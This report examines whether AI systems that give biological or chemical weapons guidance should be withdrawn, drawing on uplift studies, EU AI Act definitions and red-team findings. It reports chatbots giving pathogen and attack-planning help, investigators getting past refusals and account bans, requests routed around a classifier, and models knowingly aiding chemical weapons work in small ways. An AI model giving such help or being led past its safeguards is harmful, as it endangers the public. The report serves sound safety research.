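# Should AI Systems That Give Biological or Chemical Weapons Guidance Be Withdrawn from the Market?

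## What counts as weapons guidance, and what would withdrawal mean?

Weapons guidance is output from an AI system that goes beyond general education and would help a person acquire, make, improve or use a biological or chemical weapon. The systems involved are mostly general-purpose ones, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, which companies offer to the public for almost any task involving text, from writing letters to planning laboratory work. Some systems on general sale have given users detailed guidance of this kind, which raises the question of whether such products should stay on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes how several major companies released models with additional protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

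Explaining how nerve agents affect the body, or why states banned them, is general education. Weapons guidance includes instructions for production, help with finding out why an attempt failed, and help with obtaining legally controlled materials. The topic of a question does not by itself determine whether the answer is guidance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. The answer could be used for teaching and defence, but it could also inform an attacker. Accuracy matters too, because false instructions help nobody, however confident they sound, and it often takes a specialist to tell whether instructions are correct.

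### Models, systems and downloads

An AI model is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture that specifies how a computer applies them to an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else the provider has added, such as filters or standing instructions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) settled on roughly these definitions after a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, many of which left the boundary vague. *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, similarly says that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

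Safeguards, the measures that stop a capable model from giving harmful help, can be part of the model or of the system around it. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so a trained refusal belongs to the model. Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring belong to the system. A classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, follows the same division and adds safeguards outside AI, such as order screening by firms that make synthetic DNA.

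Companies often sell a whole AI system under the name of its model, which blurs the distinction between the two. But that distinction can determine what an official order achieves. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT from operating in the country, citing the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model throughout. An order against a system can therefore leave its model unchanged and available to run other products.

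What withdrawal would mean also depends on how people access a model. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, so the company can change a filter, close an account or cut off access for everyone. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from none for outsiders, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to the full release of weights, data and code. For withdrawal, the important distinction is whether the weights have left the company's control. Models whose weights have been released come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and malicious users can remove the safeguards far more easily than on a hosted model.

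Specialised biological tools, which are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins, are a related case. Most are open-weight, and a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

### Three situations behind one phrase

Saying that an AI system "provides weapons guidance" can mean three different things. The system may answer a user who asks directly. It may refuse direct requests but answer when a user tries a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked. Or it may contain relevant knowledge learned from scientific texts in training, while its safeguards have stopped every attempt by testers to extract it.

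A publisher might run a website for a school mathematics textbook and keep the answer key in the site's database because teachers need it for marking. If any pupil who types "answers to chapter four" receives them, the site has no access control, and the publisher should take the page down until it does. If the login turns pupils away but one finds a flaw in it after an afternoon of trying, the publisher needs to know how much skill the trick took, whether other pupils can repeat it and how soon staff can fix the flaw. Closing the site would deprive every teacher of it over a fault that might take an hour to fix. If the repair fails and pupils find a new flaw each week, closure starts to look reasonable. If nobody has got past the login, having the key in the database is a good reason to keep testing but no reason to close the site.

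The same distinctions apply to evidence about AI. Researchers sometimes test a model with its safeguards switched off to learn what it could contribute at worst. A bad result in such a test shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, but a customer who types the same question into the finished product may get a refusal. A bad result from plain questions put to the public version bears on withdrawal much more directly, because it shows how the product itself behaves.

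The claim that a system's safeguards hold is always provisional. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, covering many kinds of forbidden behaviour besides weapons. They add that attackers have consistently found new methods after developers blocked old ones. A clean test record therefore shows only that particular testers failed with the resources they had, and a system can move from the category whose safeguards hold to the category that jailbreaks defeat without any change to the product. The categories are even less stable for open-weight models, because a model that refuses on the day of its release may answer plain requests once a skilled user has altered a copy.

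### Why biological and chemical weapons stand apart

States banned biological weapons outright in a 1972 convention and chemical weapons in a 1993 one, whereas they mostly license firearms and explosives. Information also matters more for these weapons than for nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which hardly anyone but a state can obtain, so advice alone doesn't get a private group far. Biological and chemical weapons use materials and equipment closer to those of ordinary science and industry, and expertise is a larger part of the barrier. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems can lower this barrier by combining scattered information and tailoring it to a user's purpose. They also note that some experts disagree, saying that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices.

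Chemical and biological weapons can differ greatly in how far their harm spreads. A chemical does not reproduce, so harming more people requires making and releasing more of it, and the harm ends when the substance disperses or breaks down. Some pathogens, however, spread from person to person, so a small release could in principle start a pandemic. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, treats transmissibility as the most important distinction. It describes toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as dangerous, even to large groups, but "self-limited", and recommends that evaluators test first for abilities that could help create transmissible agents. On this view, the category "biological weapon" is too broad, since a toxin behaves more like a chemical than like a contagious virus.

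Chemical weapons are probably easier to produce than biological ones. Living agents are hard to obtain, keep alive and spread, and much of the skill comes only from laboratory practice. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon in the 1990s. Its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no confirmed casualties, while its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. One group's record is thin evidence, and biology has changed since the 1990s, but it suggests why a regulator might worry that chemical guidance is more likely to lead to an attack, while biological guidance could lead to the worst one. Researchers have given chemical risk less attention, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a general statement about "biological and chemical risk" may rest mainly on tests in biology.

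### Dual-use information, uplift and marginal risk

Dual-use information is knowledge that can serve both peaceful work, such as medicine, and weapons work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which lets a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous organism. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that better methods of chemical synthesis may support both medicines and toxic substances. The weapons treaties address the same problem for materials by considering purpose, so a toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if a factory holds it for peaceful ends and in a quantity that fits those ends. The company behind a chatbot can seldom verify the purpose of a request.

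Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task with an AI system, compared with the same person using other available sources. In experiments it usually appears as a difference between two groups:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate with other sources only

In a hypothetical study, if 25 of 100 people complete a task with a chatbot and 10 of 100 comparable people complete it with a search engine and textbooks, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers can seldom measure uplift on real weapons work, which might break national law or the treaties, so they often use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

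Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what already exists in books, on the internet and in other models. It concerns society as a whole and depends on things that an uplift experiment leaves out, such as how many people with bad intentions use the system and what they would use without it. In the textbook example, closing the website achieves little if the answer key is also in the town library. But if regulators always measure a new model against the last one, each increase in risk can look negligible while the total grows. Ten successive releases that each raise the overall risk by 2 percent together raise it by about 22 percent. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about open-weight releases.

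### From blocking a topic to deleting the weights

Withdrawal can be partial or complete. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, from banning individual users, to limiting the number of requests and filtering outputs, to shutting the model down entirely. The table adapts these options to weapons guidance.

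| Measure | What the provider does | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a topic | Filters requests and answers on one subject, or trains the model to refuse them | Everything else |
| Restricting users | Bans certain accounts, or opens some functions only to verified people | Full use for those who pass the check |
| Suspension | Switches the service off during an investigation or repair | Nothing until it resumes |
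| Rollback | Replaces the current version with an earlier one | The earlier version |
| Withdrawal | Stops making the product available on the market | Any copies they already have |
| Recall | Takes back or disables what users already have | Nothing |
| Deleting the weights | Destroys the trained parameters it holds | Nothing, unless another copy exists |

Providers can combine these measures. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper that tests AI agents on biological tasks, favours keeping some highly dual-use abilities out of widely available models while letting accredited scientists use them. This combines a topic block with a check on users. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for removing several versions at once when nobody is sure which are affected. They also list a moratorium, under which a model stays off the market until independent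 reviewers approve its return. Deleting a model has the same immediate effect on users as switching off the service, but it also removes the risk that a model left on a server can later return to service or be stolen.

Nearly all of this depends on the model being hosted. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their scheme because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for those models.

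### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to have a system that deployers already have returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. Making a system available includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so a free chatbot can fall under both definitions. Lawmakers amended other parts of the article in 2026 but did not change these two definitions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

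The distinction between withdrawal and recall comes from the law on physical goods. A shop withdraws a faulty toaster by taking it off the shelves, while a recall covers the toasters already in people's kitchens. The distinction nearly disappears for a hosted chatbot, because users don't have their own copies and shutting down the service ends both supply and use. It is sharper for open weights, because a developer can withdraw the model by taking down the download page but cannot disable the copies on other people's computers.

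Two details of the wording may cause trouble. First, the Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". Someone who chats with an assistant at home is therefore not a deployer, and the definition of recall does not mention such users. This hardly matters for a hosted service, since a shutdown reaches everybody, but it might for software on a private laptop. Second, the definitions of recall and withdrawal refer only to an AI system, although the European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model". The natural reading applies the definitions to models too, but Article 3 does not make this explicit, and a provider could argue about whether adding a new filter around an unchanged model is enough to comply.

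## Do AI systems on the market give such guidance?

Some do, or did until recently. In 2026 two American newspapers, a university researcher and a leading AI company each published evidence that chatbots on the market had helped people with questions about biological weapons, poisons or closely related research. Government auditors found similar failures with other kinds of weapon. The evidence is uneven because in some cases the chatbot answered a plain request, while in others testers first had to defeat its safeguards, or the safeguards did not cover the research in question.

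### Answers to plain requests

The best-known evidence is a New York Times article from April 2026, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which describes what several scientists obtained from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. According to The Star's full reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), experts who vet AI products for catastrophic risks had shared more than a dozen conversations with the Times. The Times withheld the most dangerous details and showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity.

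The clearest case of a plain request came from an anonymous scientist in the American Midwest. He asked Google's Deep Research, which compiles long reports, how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received about 8,000 words. He found errors in them but thought they could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Google replied that its newest models no longer answer the more serious of the newspaper's examples, including this one. This suggests Google now thinks its products should refuse the question, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all maintained that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. The newspaper also mentioned a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

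In the article's most alarming story, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, in the summer of 2025 to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said that the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then planned an attack using it, including points he had not thought to ask about. The company later added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot, so nobody outside the company can check whether the version on sale behaves the same way.

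In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, a paper from the same month, Richter (2026) makes a stronger claim about one product, Gemini 3 Pro. He first put 73 harmless science questions, in a beginner's wording, to Gemini, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. He measured practical detail by counting the figures in each answer, such as times and temperatures, and Gemini scored highest on 78 percent of the questions. He then tried 11 questions that each hinted at a possible harmful purpose, and judged that Gemini often missed the hint. Finally, he held four longer conversations with Gemini, of 8 to 19 prompts each. Three concerned biological agents or toxins, and he rated two of those conversations as highly severe. The fourth concerned an industrial chemical used in explosives. By his account, Gemini supplied details of production and, in some cases, of dispersal,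 and he did not need to declare a harmful aim.

The paper's weak point is how Richter checked the answers. He is its only author, and to avoid publishing the answers, he asked Gemini's own browser assistant to confirm his descriptions of them as true or false. The assistant could confirm that a conversation covered a subject, but its agreement is poor evidence that the instructions were correct, and Richter mentions no review by an outside specialist. Counting the figures doesn't show that the instructions were correct either, because wrong temperatures count as much as right ones. Richter also ran the four weapons conversations only on Gemini, so they don't show whether its competitors would have refused. The paper includes no reply from Google.

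Ordinary users of a chatbot may behave differently from scientists testing it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. Some received instructions pitched at the level of a high school student. Specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

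OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and refers users to the police when it finds a credible real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

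Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the queries, although it strongly implied that they came from real users rather than testers. If some of those users had to get around a refusal first, their cases are jailbreaks rather than plain requests. A high share of the queries also concerned poisons. A question about poisoning one person is grave but very different from a question about starting an epidemic, so a single total for both is a poor measure of either.

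At least one criminal case involves a chatbot. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the man had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online, and Google said it did not know enough to comment. The case suggests that people with violent aims consult these products, but it is not known whether the answers brought the physician any closer to a weapon.

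There is less evidence about chemical weapons specifically. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a February 2026 assessment in which Anthropic tested its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in settings where they operated a computer. Anthropic found instances of the models "knowingly supporting — in small ways" efforts to develop chemical weapons, and described the overall risk as low but not negligible. A developer has little reason to invent such a finding, but we can't tell from "small ways" whether the help would have made any difference.

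### Answers after a safeguard failed

Other cases began with a refusal. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, supplied several of the New York Times transcripts. When he asked ChatGPT about dispersing material from the air, it warned him repeatedly and declined to help, but later in the conversation it modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. OpenAI said that the example would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. The case better illustrates an inconsistent refusal than a dangerous answer, since pollen is harmless.

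Some of Esvelt's other transcripts fall between a plain request and a jailbreak, because he did not always ask openly. Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the economic damage they could do. Google said an earlier model had produced the answers, and that its own biologists considered them public and harmless. Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin intended for rodents, which he thought a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, distinguishing text that sounds plausible from what a person would need to act.

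The newspaper's reporters then tried a well-known kind of jailbreak themselves, and ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus. OpenAI replied that it regularly monitors for such weaknesses. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome". In July 2026 the technology company Cisco reported tests in which no major chatbot fully resisted attempts to obtain biological weapons information (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

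The most systematic test by a public body covered explosives and attacks on the power grid with drones or firearms, not biological or chemical weapons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack. Two gave plans for a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, one for a drone attack on the grid and one for an attack on it with firearms. In every case the requests triggered safeguards, such as a refusal or an account suspension, and the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but estimated that assembling the plans would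 otherwise have taken weeks or months.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to either the bomb or the grid scenario, tested each one once, and did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. They checked the answers through research and surveillance, and consulted the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually and had improved their safeguards since the spring.

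One run per platform is too few to rank the four products, but together the runs give some evidence of how well safeguards withstand persistent testers. If a capable investigator had an even chance of success on each platform, and the attempts were independent, all four would succeed about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). The true chance of success was therefore probably better than even, at least for these scenarios and investigators.

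GAO's result on explosives does not directly apply to biology, because companies may build separate safeguards for different subjects. Anthropic, for example, already ran a classifier for dangerous biology when it announced new ones for high-yield explosives and weapons development some months after the GAO tests. A platform that failed on explosives in April might have blocked a question about a pathogen on the same day. But GAO did find that a refusal, or even a suspended account, did not stop a determined user of any of the four products.

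### Research that safeguards stopped, and research they let through

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026, describes the new classifiers and five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. It found the cases by investigating activity on its service, and its own staff judged them.

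| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread or evade immunity | Received a request to write a grant application; later edited research documents | Blocked the application; the later editing went through |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped to plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | Kept the work off the stronger models; weaker ones answered |
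| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through as dual-use work |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software for optimising toxins | Helped to build both | Let most of it through, by design |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Let most of it through, by design |

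The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation." Several details raised suspicion. The users concealed their location to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions, the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. None of this proves a weapons programme, and a scientist in a country where Anthropic does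 not offer Claude has to hide their location even to use it for vaccine research.

The chikungunya application is the closest case to one in which a model has relevant knowledge but its safeguards hold. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. But the scientists were using Claude through another company's platform, whose developer routed the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms. A safeguard can work on one product while the user gets help elsewhere, which limits what withdrawing any single product could achieve.

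In the bird flu case, the classifiers kept the scientist from using Anthropic's stronger models, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 answered thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and some help with study design. New York Times reporters had encountered the same policy in the spring, when they asked about a microbe that attacks crops. The current version of Claude refused and suggested an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That argument is reasonable if the older model is less capable, but it means that a company's other products may still answer questions its newest product refuses.

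In the three remaining cases, the classifier did not fail at the task Anthropic designed it for, which was to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons with catastrophic potential. The scientists were experts, and their stated goals included painkillers and understanding weakened viruses better. Claude answered their plain requests, but whether its answers were weapons guidance depends on the scientists' purpose, which Anthropic could not establish. The company concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate harmful from legitimate uses in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evaded its controls, not that Claude has worsened an imminent biological threat.

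Readers have to take most of this on trust, because Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the details others would need to judge them. For scale, it reports that a review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How often it happens, and whether the answers would work

Any one of the documented failures is enough to refute a claim that a product always refuses, but they don't show how often a product fails in everyday use. Measuring that would require counting all the harmful requests its users make and the harmful answers they receive. The Wall Street Journal's "hundreds" is the number of people who asked and came to OpenAI's attention, not the number who received answers. "Some got answers" would be true if 3 out of 300 people received detailed instructions, a failure rate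 of 1 percent, or if 150 did, which would mean the safeguards hardly worked. The scientists' transcripts have a different bias, because testers look for failures and newspapers print the worst ones.

Companies sometimes publish their own refusal rates. Richter mentions Meta's claim that its model Muse Spark refuses 98 percent of requests about biological weapons. Even if that is right, 2 requests in every 100 get through, and the figure depends on which requests Meta chose to test.

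The evidence also lags behind the products. The Journal reported in July 2026 on conversations that had begun a year earlier, and GAO released its findings seven months after the tests. By then the companies could say they had changed their models or safeguards, and an outsider could verify this only by testing again. An old failure still helps show how carefully a company checked its product before selling it, but it is weaker evidence that the version now on sale is dangerous.

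It is even harder to establish whether the answers would work. The specialists who read the New York Times transcripts disagreed more about who could use the text than about the text itself. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced users.

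These are judgements about text, and nobody followed the instructions to the end. Esvelt came closest in 2023, when ChatGPT accurately told him which materials to buy for a dangerous pathogen. He put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration showed that a chatbot could help an expert identify what to buy, but it did not test assembly, where Palacios expects amateurs to fail. Only controlled uplift studies can measure how much easier the guidance makes that step.

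## How much does the guidance help someone make a weapon?

In studies so far, AI has helped beginners a great deal with hard biology questions at a computer and much less with laboratory work. But the laboratory evidence comes from tests of mid-2025 models, and newer models contain more knowledge. There is little evidence about chemical weapons.

### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift study needs a comparison group with only the internet, so that researchers can separate what the chatbot added from what a search engine would have found. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the debate to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots identified candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour and suggested ways to acquire them. Because the exercise had no internet-only group, it showed that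 chatbots could supply such information, but not that they made it easier to find.

The choice of participants matters as much as the comparison. Most studies recruit novices, because the main worry is that AI will let unskilled people do what only specialists could do before. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A study of novices may therefore understate how much AI would help a biology graduate.

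Researchers also have to choose between test questions, written plans and laboratory work. Test questions have an answer key, so marking is quick and objective. Specialists have to estimate whether written plans would work. Laboratory work gives the clearest result, because the cells either grow or die, but it takes weeks and has to use harmless materials. Success at one kind of task doesn't guarantee success at another, so someone who does well on test questions may still fail in the laboratory.

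### The steps from intention to attack

An attacker has to do much more than find information. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a chain that begins with a harmful intention and an idea. The attacker then needs biological data, such as a genome, and has to turn it into a live organism, grow and test it, and finally release it. For a planning exercise, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, divided the work slightly differently and added getting hold of materials, staying safe and avoiding detection. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

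An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chances of the steps are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. The attack then succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If AI raises the chance at one step to 90 percent, the total rises to a little under 6 percent. If it raises every step to just 60 percent, the total rises to nearly 8 percent. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than excellent help with one, but help with other steps can't make up for a step that the attacker can't do at all.

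### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

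The AI group could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the companies' filters worked. For the other group, the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the organisers randomly assigned them to groups.

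Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help, though they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The table gives the results, some calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

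| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (preparatory) | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. Only nine people finished the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

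The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed also expected many more people to finish than did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" therefore means that the trial did not find a large effect, but a moderate one is still possible.

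Other results suggest that AI gave some help. More people in the AI group reached each intermediate step that the researchers tracked, except one of the 22. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the trial's best single estimate, but it is weaker evidence than the main measure because the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

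Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not ask for the right ones any sooner.

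The work was also easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the separate tasks into one process. But the models are now old. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, mentions laboratory trials of more capable models, but these were still at an early stage.

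### Biology tasks at a computer

The effect of AI is much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer, or "in silico". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience took on longer coding problems, each under only one of these conditions. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

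After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures and is somewhat higher than a plain ratio of accuracies. The plain ratio is about 3.5, which is still a very large effect.

Novices with AI even outscored specialists on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had specialists' scores. On a test about human pathogens, for example, novices scored 10 percent with the internet alone and 41 percent with AI, while specialists scored 31 percent. But the comparison probably overstates the novices' relative ability, because they had ample time and the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

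On most tests, the best AI model did better alone than novices did with AI. In one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 percent, while the best model scored 49 percent by itself. The novices were apparently overruling good answers or failing to ask for them. If so, chatbots could help people more as they learn to use them better, even if the models stayed the same.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. Novices scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the scientific paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices therefore had to understand the right source rather than find it. This explanation fits the idea that much of AI's help comes from finding and combining information. However, Zhang and colleagues also left out part of the instructions by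 mistake, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, because about 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. This conclusion is probably too strong. At least one of the tests leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard would often have had no reason to block the question.

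### What newer models know about viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test is a fixed set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and it leaves out hazardous material. It became standard evidence in 2025, when the leading model scored 43.8 percent and virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1 percent, according to Chan and colleagues. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5 percent on the test with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI.

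More recent models score higher. Reflection ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 version of the test. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. The 2025 figures come from a different set of questions, so the rise from 43.8 to 56.4 percent is only a rough measure of progress. On the separate test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, well above the 31 percent Reflection uses as its expert benchmark.

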